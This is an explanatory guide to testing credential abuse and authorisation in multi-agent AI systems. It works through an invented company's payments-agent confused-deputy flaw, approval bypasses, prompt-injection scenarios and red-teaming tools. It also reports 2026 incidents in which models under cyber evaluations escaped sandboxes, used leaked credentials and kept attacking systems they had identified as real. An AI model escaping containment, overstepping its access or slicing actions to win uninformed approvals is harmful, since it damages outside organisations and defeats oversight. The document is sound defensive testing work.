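To test the audience check, the testers need a token that is acceptable in every respect except the system it was issued for. A token for the wrong system is often wrong in other ways too. The room-booking token, for example, might also lack permission to use any agent. If the helpdesk agent's control rejects it for that reason, the testers haven't tested the audience check.

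When a clerk asks for something only a manager may have, the language model may decline before any access control has to act, perhaps because the request looks suspicious or the model's instructions forbid it. A differently worded request might succeed, so the testers should record the declined request as "control not reached" instead of "refused". To reach the control, the company can temporarily replace the model with a short script that always makes the forbidden call, using a dummy director's account as the target.

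Testers need to check for two separate failures with an identity from another company. The outsider may be able to start the agent at Maya's company, or he may start his own company's agent and receive her company's data from it. ServiceNow gave every customer the same secret, which shows how the separation between companies can fail at a single point.

Many organisations require a person to approve risky actions, and Huang recommends testing whether anyone can get around that approval. Testers can replay an approval by presenting it again after it has been used, change the amount after the manager has approved it, or have the requester approve her own request, as the impostor could at ServiceNow. Replay tests won't catch another problem, which ZwillGen describes. An agent may divide a serious action into steps that each look harmless, or describe the action too narrowly when it asks for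 approval. Every approval is then new and valid, but the person has agreed to something without understanding it.

In the last kind of attempt, a caller whom one agent must refuse tries to reach it through another agent that accepts her. Surapani and colleagues say that in a well-designed system, authority can only shrink as one agent passes a task to the next. To enforce this, the receiving agent's access control has to check both whether the calling agent's credential is valid and whose authority the request carries.

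### From attempt to finding

In the invented company, a clerk's request may reach the expenses agent, but only a finance manager's request may continue from there to the payments agent. A clerk's request passed to the payments agent by another agent is therefore one of the 48 combinations that the controls should refuse.

At 10:14 a tester signs in to chat as the clerk and asks the expenses agent to have a £40 claim paid today. No manager has approved the claim, and the money would go to a dummy account. The expenses agent replies that it has passed the request on. The tester can't tell from the reply alone whether the payments agent refused, is waiting or has paid.

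The access layer's log shows that the payments agent's invocation control accepted a request from the expenses agent's service account at 10:14, but it doesn't include the clerk's name. The payments agent's log records that the agent started, looked up the claim and called the payments system. The payments system now holds a £40 payment that will go out overnight unless someone stops it.

The testers need all three records. The access log alone shows what looks like normal traffic between two agents. The payments system shows a payment that nobody approved, but not how the request got in. The agent's log connects that traffic to the payment. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording the time, the tool, the command and the testers' network address for every test. For agents, ZwillGen also keeps the prompts, the agent's plans, its tool calls and any changes to its settings.

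Two comparisons narrow down the cause. When the tester, still signed in as the clerk, asks the payments agent directly through chat, the control blocks the request. When she signs in as the finance manager and sends the request through the expenses agent, it succeeds, as it should. The company's rule works in chat, but the control on requests from other agents checks only which agent is calling, which makes the expenses agent a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

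The testers can report that any clerk can get an unapproved claim paid by asking the expenses agent. Authorisation at the payments agent failed, and the payments system had no control that checked for an approval. Developers could fix the authorisation by having the expenses agent send a token that names both itself and the clerk, and having the payments agent's control check the clerk's rights. They could also make the payments system reject any claim without a manager's approval.

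This attempt succeeded at every step. Others will stop partway, and the testers should record where. If the agent starts but its model refuses the request, or the target system rejects the agent's call, no money is transferred. The invocation control has still failed, because it should have prevented that person from starting the agent. The agent may also have read confidential records before it stopped.

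### What general AI red-teaming tools leave out

An organisation might try to automate all this with existing software for attacking AI systems, such as Microsoft's free and open-source PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit). PyRIT sends hostile prompts to an AI system, adapts them over several turns, uses another model to score the replies and stores the results.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) compares PyRIT with the requirements in Huang's guide and notes that PyRIT does not natively model authorisation, tool use or an agent's internal state. Roles and permissions in a PyRIT test are simulated. For example, a tester can write a prompt that describes the user as an administrator whose rights have just ended, and see whether the model still follows the user's requests. Because no identity system has revoked those rights, this tests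 the model's judgement rather than the company's controls.

PyRIT also can't observe an agent's tool calls, only the text of its replies. It tests one target at a time, which rules out the clerk's attempt through the expenses agent, and it doesn't cover ways around authentication. The Alliance rates PyRIT's support for testing agents through prompts at 80% and its support for checking what the whole system does at 40%. These are judgements about agent security in general. For a credential-abuse test, even 40% looks too high, because the tester would have to add both the credentials and the records of what happened.

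Scoring an agent only on its replies can miss access-control failures or count ones that didn't happen. An agent that declines a former employee's request scores well, even though the former employee should not have been able to start it. If an agent claims to have reset the director's password, it scores badly even if the directory rejected the call.

Some of the guidance has the same weakness. Huang's test requirements in the authorisation part of the Alliance's guide include spoofed credentials and unauthorised calls between agents, but the example prompts are sentences to type to an agent. In one, the user asks for a team leader's privileges while the leader is away. The automated tests in *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2026) include an access-control category that covers impersonation and privilege escalation. Their scenarios are conversations of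 three to five turns with an agent that is already taking requests from the tester.

These tools are still useful for part of the work. When the clerk asks for something only a manager may have, whether the model complies can depend on the wording of the request, and PyRIT can try many wordings and record each one. For the other attempts, testers can use ordinary API testing software, which Huang also recommends, and the company's own logs. The Alliance says PyRIT would need a connection to the agent's activity records to check what an agent had actually done.

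### Whether anyone noticed

The company should decide beforehand which attempts should raise an alarm, and how quickly. A clerk picking the wrong agent once probably shouldn't raise one, but a former employee's token being used at three agents in one morning should, even if every control refuses it. Huang's guide has a separate set of tests for human oversight, in which testers measure how long an alert takes to arrive, check that it contains enough detail to act on, and see whether it goes to someone else if the first person doesn't respond.

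Refused attempts are easier to notice than successful ones. The £40 payment left no failed login or error, only a request from one agent to another. To catch it, the company's security staff would need to compare payments with approvals, or notice that the expenses agent was passing on claims that no manager had seen. The theft of METR's key was hard to spot for a similar reason.

Staff who know about a test watch more closely than usual. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish overt testing, which the technical staff know about, from covert testing, which only senior management has agreed to. Covert testing gives a better picture of everyday security, but it costs more, takes longer and doesn't test every control. For 60 combinations, a sensible compromise is to make most of the attempts openly and a few on an unannounced day. In a covert test, a trusted go-between can stop the security staff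 from treating the testers as real intruders and calling in outside help.

Scarfone and colleagues warn that administrators sometimes tighten settings before a test and restore the old ones afterwards. For example, an administrator might shorten every token's lifetime to ten minutes for the week of the test, and the former employee's token would then fail much sooner than it normally does. Unannounced attempts make it harder for administrators to prepare in this way.

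### Reporting, repair and retest

The testers should report the payments finding before the final report. Scarfone and colleagues say that testers should report a critical weakness immediately to a contact named in the plan. Administrators may then want to repair it on the spot, but Scarfone and colleagues recommend following the organisation's normal change procedure, even under pressure. A hasty repair can break something else, and it changes the system before the remaining attempts are run. If the company can't wait, the testers should record the time of the change and repeat any earlier attempts it might affect.

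The final report needs to make sense to people who will never read the logs. ZwillGen's reports explain what a realistic attacker could achieve, which people or systems it would affect, and which controls failed to prevent or detect it. They also separate problems by the kind of repair needed. Developers can fix a missing check in the code, while a model that keeps trying other routes after a refusal may need tuning, and an approval screen that hides what the manager is agreeing to needs a redesign.

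Scarfone and colleagues also recommend looking for the cause of each weakness. In the example, the company may have written its rule about finance managers before agents could call one another, and never applied it to the new entry point. If so, other agents probably have the same gap, and the company should review every connection between agents. The Alliance's guide helps less at this stage because Huang leaves repairs out of scope.

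The company makes the repairs and the testers check them. Scarfone and colleagues say the testers' duties include further testing to confirm repairs, and they warn of a conflict of interest when the same person assesses a system and is responsible for fixing it.

In the retest, the testers first repeat the clerk's request, which the payments agent's control should now refuse. They also repeat the finance manager's request to check that it still works, because developers could have blocked the clerk by switching off all calls between agents, including those the company needs. Then they vary the clerk's request. They might use a second clerk's account, in case the repair blocked only the first, and go through the helpdesk agent instead of the expenses agent. These variations guard against the "point-in-time fixes" that Costello criticised at ServiceNow.

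Finally, the organisation deletes the test accounts and cancels their tokens. The testers can then try each credential again at every entry point. If an agent still starts, the revocation check has failed and a working test credential remains.

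## How is the test kept from doing real harm?

A successful credential-abuse test starts an agent, which may send a payment, delete a record or email a customer before the tester has read its reply. On an ordinary website, a tester can usually prove a flaw just by opening a page she should not be able to see. An agent's actions are also harder to predict because its model determines the steps, so a request that led to a harmless lookup the first time may change a real account the next.

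The damage can also outlast the test, because many agents store notes from earlier tasks and use them in later ones. If a tester tells the helpdesk agent that clerks may now reset directors' passwords, and the agent saves this as a fact, it may reset a director's password weeks later when a real clerk asks.

### Amazon's rules

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), advises customers to build containment into the test environment because an agent under attack actually calls tools and sends emails. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* recommends an environment that resembles the live system closely enough to give valid findings but prevents attacks inside it from reaching anything real.

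Much of the advice is about setting up AWS's own products, but the rules would work on any platform. The table applies them to Maya's company and adds the safeguards that AWS leaves out.

| Safeguard | At Maya's company | In AWS's guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Written permission | The company's directors and the platform's owner sign before the test | No |
| Scope | The three agents are in; the payroll database is out | Yes, including a list of exclusions |
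| Purpose-made credentials | Each tester has separate accounts that expire with the test | Yes; AWS keeps credentials in a secure vault and replaces them after each round |
| Isolated copy | A second set of agents has its own memory, tools and permissions | Yes |
| Dummy data | A mock payments system records payments without sending them | Partly; AWS recommends mock services but not planted records |
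| Limits on actions | Test payments stay under £50 and go only to the company's own account | Partly, through network barriers and restricted permissions |
| Stop procedure | The testers or the company can halt everything with one phone call | No |
| Full logs | The logs cover every attempt and everything the agents did | Yes; AWS also checks them for activity outside the scope |
| Removal of access | The company deletes the accounts and cancels the tokens | Partly, by replacing the credentials |

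Testers call the document that records these terms the rules of engagement. The company can give permission only for what it controls. Its agents run on a rented platform and may look things up in another firm's software, so the platform's owner and the other firm must also agree to the test, or their systems must stay out of scope.

Expiry dates are weak protection when the test is checking whether they are enforced, so the company should also be able to revoke all of a test account's rights. Testers need to guard test credentials as carefully as real ones, because AWS warns that shared or long-lived test credentials can end up in logs and even in the final report.

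A limit on what the agent can do has to take effect after the control being tested. If the company blocks the clerk's test account from reaching the payments agent, the unapproved £40 claim will fail without testing the company's normal rules. The company can instead let the payments system decide on the claim, then hold any payment before it reaches the bank. This shows the testers whether the claim would have been paid, without any money being lost.

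The stop procedure covers who can halt the test, how to reach them and what makes halting compulsory, such as a real employee's data appearing in a reply. Cancelling the testers' credentials may not be enough, because an agent may continue a long task and the £40 payment is already scheduled to go out overnight. Someone has to be able to stop the agents themselves and cancel anything they have scheduled, and the company should rehearse this before the first attempt.

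For groups of agents, AWS recommends testing each connection by itself before testing the whole chain. Maya's company would first test the link between the expenses agent and the payments agent, with the mock payments system behind it. If that link doesn't check who made the request, the testers will find out before a claim can pass through every agent and reach a bank.

### An isolated copy or the live system

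Testers can safely try the most destructive attempts on an isolated copy, such as getting the payments agent to pay a hundred false claims. But the copy may lack some of the live system's weaknesses. An engineer who sets up a second helpdesk agent will probably give it a new service account with the rights listed in the current documentation. The live agent's account may have picked up extra rights over the years, and the live agent may still respond to an email address that everyone has forgotten. Testers working on the copy would miss both problems.

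Whether a copy includes a fault depends on where the fault is. A faithful copy of a ServiceNow customer's system would probably have included the shared secret, but a copy of METR's systems would probably have left out the researcher's personal server.

Testing the live system avoids this problem. Most of the 48 forbidden combinations at Maya's company should fail, and a refused request normally changes nothing except a log, so much of the testing is less dangerous than it sounds. The danger comes from requests that succeed, so testers can choose ones that would do little harm if they did.

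Testers can limit their requests to read-only actions. With the former employee's token, a tester can ask the expenses agent for the status of a claim rather than ask it to file one. An answer proves that the control failed without changing any claim. The tester may still see somebody's private data, and the agent may save the conversation in its memory. A read-only request also can't show whether the agent would have made a change. At ServiceNow, such a request would have shown that an outsider could start an agent, but not that the agent could create an administrator.

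Planted records reduce the privacy problem. The company adds a fictional employee to the live system, with an expense claim that contains a phrase found nowhere else. If the phrase appears in a reply, the agent has read the claim, and the tester did not need to ask about a real person. The tester can also ask the agent to edit a planted record, to check whether it can make changes. Some privacy risk remains because the agent may open other people's claims while it looks for the right one.

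A sensible plan for Maya's company would use both the copy and the live system. The testers would make every attempt on the copy and compare its accounts, permissions and entry points with the live ones. They would then repeat the attempts on the live system with harmless requests and planted records, starting where the two systems differ.

### When models under test attacked outsiders

In 2026 several AI companies found that models they were testing had broken into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. The tests measured how well the models could attack computers, not whether an agent access layer worked, but a team testing for credential abuse could repeat the testers' mistakes.

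Many of the incidents involved Irregular, an Israeli company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models for their developers. Its test environments contained fictional companies for the models to attack and should have had no internet connection, but some had one by mistake. In May, Google's Gemini got into three real companies, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Gemini guessed a password at one, which had the same name as a fictional target, and used publicly available credentials at the other two. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases.

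Irregular told Google about the breaches at the end of July. Google made sure the three companies knew, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Google also notified the authorities. But Google confirmed the breaches publicly only in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. It argued that disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no damage.

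Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found more damaging cases when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, all involving Irregular's environments, in which models entered the systems of three organisations. In the worst case, a model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic discovered them only in late July. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

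Meta and OpenAI also disclosed breaches during Irregular's tests, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. OpenAI said its model had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target (statement quoted in Willison, 2026, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*).

OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July. The Irish Times connects Irregular with that breach too, but OpenAI (2026) describes the test as internal. This test was deliberately isolated, but the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI later disclosed that the models had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They passed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read from the other two.

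Modal, which runs other firms' code on its servers, was one company drawn into the incident. It told Axios that the fault lay in a customer's code and that its platform was not compromised (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026).

The outsiders' controls had also failed, since a password was guessable and owners had left working credentials in public. A commentary in SC Media argues that the leaked credentials are the main issue. That point is useful to the owners, but it doesn't excuse the testers, because finding a credential in public doesn't give anyone permission to use it.

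Anthropic halted all its cyber tests the day it found the first signs of trouble, and says it will monitor tests and check its suppliers more closely. Irregular says it has fixed the faults and, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, plans to document its test setups better and improve its log monitoring. Outsiders can't easily check these repairs. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", since Irregular gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the changes.

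### If the testers use AI agents

Some security testers already use AI agents to make the attempts, and AWS sells one for this purpose. The incidents suggest that a credential-abuse team should restrict such an agent to a fixed list of systems and enforce the list through the network. Before the test, someone should try to reach an outside website from the agent's machine and confirm that it fails. In the tests Anthropic reviewed, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that this was false.

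Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its instructions had explained which systems were in scope. Clear instructions are therefore worth writing, but they can't replace the network barrier. The Hugging Face breach showed that a capable model may get through a barrier too, so a person needs to watch the agent as it works and be able to stop it. If the agent finds a credential that nobody issued for the test, it should report the credential and leave it alone.

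Testers also can't rely on a model to stop when it reaches a real system. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as real in all four of its runs and continued each time. A newer research model did stop, but Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Irregular argues in its defence that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. That is reasonable when the aim is to measure what a model could do in an attacker's hands, but the argument is weak for an assumed-breach test, where the testers already have a credential and a list of agents. The AI companies had also switched off some of their models' usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Credential-abuse testers aren't measuring the attacking model, so they can leave its safeguards on and use ordinary software for any attempt it declines to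 make.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

Testing a system without permission may be a crime. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, makes it an offence to try to get into a computer system while knowing that the access is unauthorised, whether or not the attempt succeeds or causes damage. A researcher who presents a stolen token to a stranger's helpdesk agent could therefore commit the offence even if the agent never starts.

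The Record notes that the incidents at Irregular could raise questions under computer-misuse and data-protection laws, because the outside organisations never agreed to be targets. A law that depends on what the intruder knew is hard to apply to a model whose operators told it that it was in a simulation.

Uninvited researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by renting their own account on a platform and testing agents there, but the provider's terms may forbid even this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that terms written to deter misuse can make researchers fear suspension or legal action for testing in good faith. They recommend safe harbours, which would protect researchers from both if they follow published rules of engagement, disclose their findings responsibly, avoid taking or misusing sensitive information and break no other law. In a dispute,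 researchers would have to show that they had met these conditions.

The main argument for a safe harbour is that outsiders find faults that owners have missed, as Costello did at ServiceNow, and may keep quiet if reporting them is dangerous. Hired testers could also benefit. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors are usually much smaller than the AI companies they examine, and may turn down the riskiest systems because a lawsuit could cost far more than the work pays.

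Brundage and colleagues, however, warn of a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor the auditor is responsible for harm. Agents also make harm harder to avoid in practice. An uninvited researcher has no isolated copy to test, no planted records and nobody to call if a payment goes through. She may intend to avoid sensitive information, but the agent decides which records to open.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that, before any legislation is passed, developers of the most advanced AI models publish permission to test, provide a channel for reports and promise not to retaliate. The same steps would suit a company that only runs agents. Given the risks, Maya's company would do best to limit that permission to an isolated copy with dummy claims in it, even though outsiders would then miss faults that exist only in the live system. Its promise would bind nobody else, so a prosecutor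 or another firm on the same platform could still take action against testers.

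## What can the results prove?

After the test, Maya's company has a log of at least sixty attempts. Its directors want to know whether the agents are safe, but they can use the log to answer only narrower questions. Five measures cover most of these. The results in this table are invented.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result at Maya's company |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden invocations that succeeded | Forbidden combinations in which an agent started, out of all those tried | 2 of 48 (4%) |
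| Legitimate invocations wrongly refused | Permitted combinations that failed, out of all those tried | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Attempts detected | Attempts that staff noticed, out of those that should have raised an alarm | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Time to detection | From the attempt to the moment a person notices it | Median of 9 minutes; 7 attempts never noticed |
| Time until a revoked credential stops working | From the cancellation to the point after which every request fails | 52 minutes, against a promised 60 |

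The two attempts that succeeded were the clerk's £40 claim and an email from the former employee that started the helpdesk agent. The 4% success rate is not a thief's chance of getting in, because thieves don't pick combinations at random, and one who tried all 48 would get in twice. The rate also gives the same weight to an agent that answers questions and an agent that pays out money. The report should therefore list every successful attempt and what it gave access to. The rate is more useful for comparing this year's test with next year's, provided both use the same combinations.

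Testers also need to count the same unit throughout, such as runs or requests. *APort Vault* (2026) reports attacks on the payment controls of AI agents. At its fifth level, 4,960 runs produced 9,385 payment requests, because models often tried again after a refusal. The control refused every request, so counting requests instead of runs would nearly double the reported number of refusals.

The median detection time of nine minutes covers only the 13 attempts that somebody noticed. The other seven have no detection time, so the median alone would make the company's monitoring look better than it was.

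### Timing a revocation

Surapani and colleagues outline a test of revocation. A user lets an agent query a database for an hour but withdraws the permission after 45 minutes. Queries before then must succeed, and a query at minute 50 must fail. The test must also cover a query already running when the user withdraws permission, and an agent that tries to reuse a saved copy of its credentials afterward.

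The measured time is only as precise as the gap between attempts. If the testers try the former employee's token once a minute, they can say it stopped working between minutes 51 and 52. They need to try it at all three agents, since the cancellation may reach one later than another.

They also need to follow any tokens derived from the first one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a cancellation may not immediately reach narrowed tokens that agents have passed on to other agents. The measured time should therefore run until the last of these tokens stops working. The same publication suggests limiting a credential to a fixed number of operations, which would limit the damage from a slow revocation. An agent can pay many claims in 52 minutes, so it is also worth counting what it did after the cancellation.

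Shortening the delay creates overhead. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) explains that checking each token with a central service adds a network request to every transaction, and that agents must keep renewing tokens that last about five minutes.

### Why legitimate requests belong in the test

A broken server that refuses everyone would score a perfect 0 out of 48 on the first measure. Only the second measure, wrongful refusals, would reveal the fault, at 12 out of 12. Surapani and colleagues say that studies almost always omit this second rate, and that a credible evaluation has to report both rates for the same realistic tasks.

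A strict defence can make an agent much less useful. Ji and colleagues report that IsolateGPT, an earlier defence for agents, had a false-positive rate of up to 20% on tasks that needed several tools, and cut the share of tasks completed by up to 34%. They had an interest in the result because they were comparing IsolateGPT with their own system, but a test that measured only blocked attacks would have missed the problem.

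Separate averages for prohibited and authorised uses can hide a control's failure to distinguish between them. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores requests in pairs. Each pair consists of a prohibited use of some information and an authorised use that the task needs. The pair's score is (1 − D) × A, where D is 1 if the prohibited use goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't, and A is 1 if the authorised use is completed and 0 if it isn't. A system scores 1 only if it gets both right.

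One method that Zhang and colleagues tested withheld most of the prohibited values but didn't score on any pair, because it judged information by its type and so withheld the authorised values too. When they tied each permission to a particular item and enforced it in code, the score rose to about 99%. They built these scenarios themselves to isolate the effect, so the figures don't predict how an ordinary company's system would perform. But testers at Maya's company can easily copy the pairing by having the clerk ask about her own expense claim and then about a colleague's.

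Legitimate requests are most informative when they resemble attacks. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models decided whether to approve an agent's actions. The models refused 16% of the harmless requests that resembled attacks, but the rate fell to about 2% after the researchers set aside an artefact caused by placeholders in their test material. Testers should therefore investigate each wrongful refusal before blaming the control. *APort Vault* contains no legitimate requests, so the paper does not estimate wrongful refusals.

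The order of the requests can also affect the results, because some controls consider a caller's history and become stricter after an incident. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes one such control and reports that low-risk tools remained available after a simulated attack. Other designs may not keep those tools available. Maya's testers should run the 12 permitted combinations before the forbidden ones and again afterwards.

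Besides the revocation test, Surapani and colleagues sketch four scenarios that mix permitted and forbidden actions:

- An email assistant summarises a user's messages, and one message contains an instruction to forward the conversation to a stranger. The assistant may read but not forward, and the log must show the attempt to forward whether or not a control blocked it.
- An agent writing a report may save files in one folder and tries to save one elsewhere. The system must block the second file and still accept the first.
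- A calendar invitation asks for the user's salary details. The agent may read the calendar but may not send the details.
- One company's agent asks another company's agent to verify an invoice. The resulting database query must be traceable to a person at the first company, and the second company's agent must not get into the first company's own records.

Surapani and colleagues propose these scenarios but report no results from them. The email and calendar scenarios test resistance to prompt injection, and the other two are better suited to testing credential abuse.

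### What a sample can miss

Maya's testers can try all 48 forbidden combinations. A company with fifty agents and the same five identities and four entry points would have 1,000 combinations, and its testers might have to test only a sample.

The arithmetic is easiest to see with the 48. Suppose the testers have time for only 16, which they choose at random, and exactly one of the 48 is faulty. They miss it if it is among the 32 that they leave out, so the probability of missing it is 32/48, or about 67%. If three are faulty, the testers miss all of them only if all three are among those 32:

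32/48 × 31/47 × 30/46 ≈ 0.29

A sample of 16 would therefore show no faults about 29% of the time if there were three, but only about 1% of the time if there were ten. So a sample with no faults is good evidence against widespread failure but poor evidence against a single fault, which is all a thief needs. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of three faults, the testers would have to try 30 combinations. For a single fault they would have to try 46, so they might as well try them all.

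These calculations assume that one attempt will expose a faulty combination. That is optimistic, because a control may reject an expired token but still accept one meant for a different system.

Testers can often do better than a random sample, because many combinations depend on the same piece of code and a mistake there breaks several at once. Twelve attempts as the former employee, one at each agent through each entry point, would reveal any route with no working check on who is calling, but not a fault that affects only the payroll program. If testers choose combinations by judgement, the percentages above do not apply, and the report should explain how they chose.

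### When repeating an attempt helps

Code that compares a token's expiry date with the clock will return the same result for the same request every time, so repeating the request a hundred times adds almost no evidence.

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) built a chain of four participants that handles a healthcare reimbursement claim, and tried 15 kinds of attack on its checks. The checks rejected 14. The researchers repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and the system rejected all 500 attempts. It also accepted all 400 legitimate runs.

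Donno and colleagues tried a different attack once, and it succeeded. It added a right to those that one agent passed to the next. The check confirmed that the correct agents were in the chain but never compared their rights, so it accepted the change. Another 500 repetitions of the failed attacks would not have found this. The researchers say that their repetitions describe deterministic behaviour and do not estimate how often the system would stop attacks in general. They also note that they tested this check in isolation, so its failure doesn't show that an outsider could get through the whole system.

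Repeating a test helps even when the code doesn't change, if the result depends on timing. For example, two requests that arrive at the same moment might both use an approval meant for one, and one server may reject a cancelled token while another still accepts it.

It matters much more when a language model makes the decision, because the same request can get a different answer the next time. Suppose Maya's company lets a model decide whether a password reset looks suspicious, and the testers want to know how often it would let the clerk reset the finance director's password. They send the request n times in separate conversations, and the model refuses every time. If the true rate of success is p, the probability of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

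(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. Ten clean trials give a bound of 26%, 48 give about 6%, and 100 give about 3%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 trials. The 48 trials here all repeat one request. The formula does not apply to 48 different combinations tried once each, because they don't share a single success rate.

The 6% bound applies to a single attempt, and a thief can try more than once. If the true rate were 6%, a thief who made the same request 48 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

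Low rates like this do occur. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) counts how often agents acted on information that was still in their memory after someone had revoked it. The information was text rather than a credential, but a model still decided whether to act on it. In one scenario, the agents exported personal data in 170 of 180 runs, which a single trial would probably have revealed. In another, they made a transfer above the permitted limit in 7 of 180 runs. At that rate, ten trials would miss the failure about two times in three, and 48 trials would miss it about 15% of the time. Adding a filter on what the agents retrieved from memory reduced the count to zero in every scenario.

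The formula also assumes the trials are independent and the rate stays the same. If the testers send all 48 requests in one conversation, the model's first refusal may influence its later responses. Changing models partway through would mix two different rates. The result applies only to the wording the testers used.

### What KedgeFlow's tests covered

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gateway between an AI agent and the systems it changes, such as a company's servers. The agent has no credential for those systems. For each action, a trusted controller issues a signed, single-use permission that names the exact action and target. The gateway checks the permission and then makes the change with its own credential.

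The tests included 12 attack scenarios in which a scripted program played a compromised agent. The program requested changes with no permission, or with one that was forged, altered, meant for a different gateway, or already used. It also tried to reach the target directly. In nine scenarios, nothing changed at the target. In two others, a valid permission produced exactly one change, even though 32 copies of the request arrived together in one scenario and the program retried after the reply was lost in the other. In the remaining scenario, the researchers deliberately set a policy that allowed a harmful action, and the gateway let it through because it enforces the policy it is given, even a bad one.

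He and Yu separately counted permissions issued, permissions used, requests that reached the target, and changes made. When the program altered the target of an approved request, for example, the counts show that the controller had issued a permission and that the gateway stopped the request before using the permission. When the reply got lost, the target recorded a change that the gateway could not confirm.

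The system's designers ran the whole test themselves on one computer, with simplified identities and a mock target. They tested three ways around the gateway and do not claim to have found every one. The target accepted changes only from a caller with the gateway's credential, and the designers say their results do not establish "protection if that token is stolen". This is the most important gap for a test of credential abuse, because a thief with that credential does not need to go through the gateway. The designers also say revocation can't recall a request the target has already accepted.

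Donno and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker holds a trusted key. They gave the hospital's agent the secret that protects the authorisation record, and it raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000. The altered request passed every check. Their design lacked a way to prove who had originally set the limit, and they recommend preserving the originator's signature or using permissions that an intermediary can only narrow.

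### No violation because nothing happened

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, describe a defence that lets an agent act only if everyone whose information influenced the action has the right to perform it. They point out that in AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing whether agents resist prompt injection, an agent may finish a run without attempting anything that has an effect, and the run will then show no violation. Their own AgentDojo runs only read data, so they don't count these runs as evidence that the defence works.

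The same thing could happen at Maya's company. Suppose the mail server was down when the testers tried the email route. All 13 forbidden email combinations would have failed, and a careless tester would count them as refusals. The two permitted email combinations would also have failed, which should make the testers suspicious. The report should then give results for 35 forbidden combinations and list the 13 email ones as untested.

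One remedy is to show that the test can detect a failure. In a separate exercise with 351 artificial cases, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three rules for deciding whose rights to check. The weakest rule checked only the person who made the request. It let through every case designed to be vulnerable, so the cases could reveal a failure. A cautious rule that checked everyone who might have contributed stopped all of those cases, but it also refused 35 of 208 legitimate tasks, or 17%. A rule based on authenticated records of who had contributed stopped all the vulnerable cases and refused no legitimate tasks. The exercise involved no language model, and its records were designed to be accurate, but real records may not be.

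Maya's testers can do something similar on the isolated copy. They switch off the helpdesk agent's audience check and present the clerk's room-booking token again. If the agent now starts, the audience check had stopped it before. If it still doesn't start, some other control is refusing the token.

### What a clean report supports and when it lapses

If the company repairs both faults and passes the retest, the testers could report that on 5 October, with the credentials and settings listed in an appendix, none of the 48 forbidden combinations started an agent and all 12 permitted ones worked. They could also report how many kinds of attempt they made for each combination. These results would not prove that nobody can misuse the agents.

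More testing would narrow the gap but not close it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give a proof that applies to any test done from outside the system. Suppose two systems behave identically in every interaction the tester tries, but differently in the next one. The tester sees the same results from both and has to give the same verdict, even if only one of them is safe. A conclusion about untried requests needs a further reason, such as knowing that all requests go through the same code.

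Results can also depend on the agent's state during the test, so testing only fresh conversations can make a control look effective when it fails later in the session. Agents often replace a long conversation with a summary to save space. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that restricts an agent's tools according to a policy, which a language model wrote in these experiments. Progent blocked planted instructions before the conversation was summarised, but afterwards the attacks succeeded in 31 of 100 cases, compared with 33 with no defence. A second run gave 26 successes, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two runs.

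Results go out of date when the system changes, although a given change affects only some of them.

| Change | Results that lapse | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new agent or entry point | The claim that the inventory is complete | Every identity at the new agent or entry point |
| A new tool, or wider rights for a service account | Findings about what a caller could reach | Attempts at actions beyond the caller's rights |
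| A new model or new instructions for it | Every result that depended on a model's decision | The repeated trials |
| A change to the sign-in service or to token lifetimes | Results on expiry, revocation and audience | All attempts with expired, cancelled or misdirected credentials |
| A change in who may do what | The expected results | The affected combinations, after the company has updated its table |

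An agent can change without an engineer changing it, so the change may go unnoticed. Surapani and colleagues point out that some agents can install add-ons, connect to new tool servers or edit their own instructions, so the agent that is running may no longer be the one that someone approved. They suggest research into tying an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its instructions, model, tools and memory, so that any change would cancel the credentials until someone approved the agent again.

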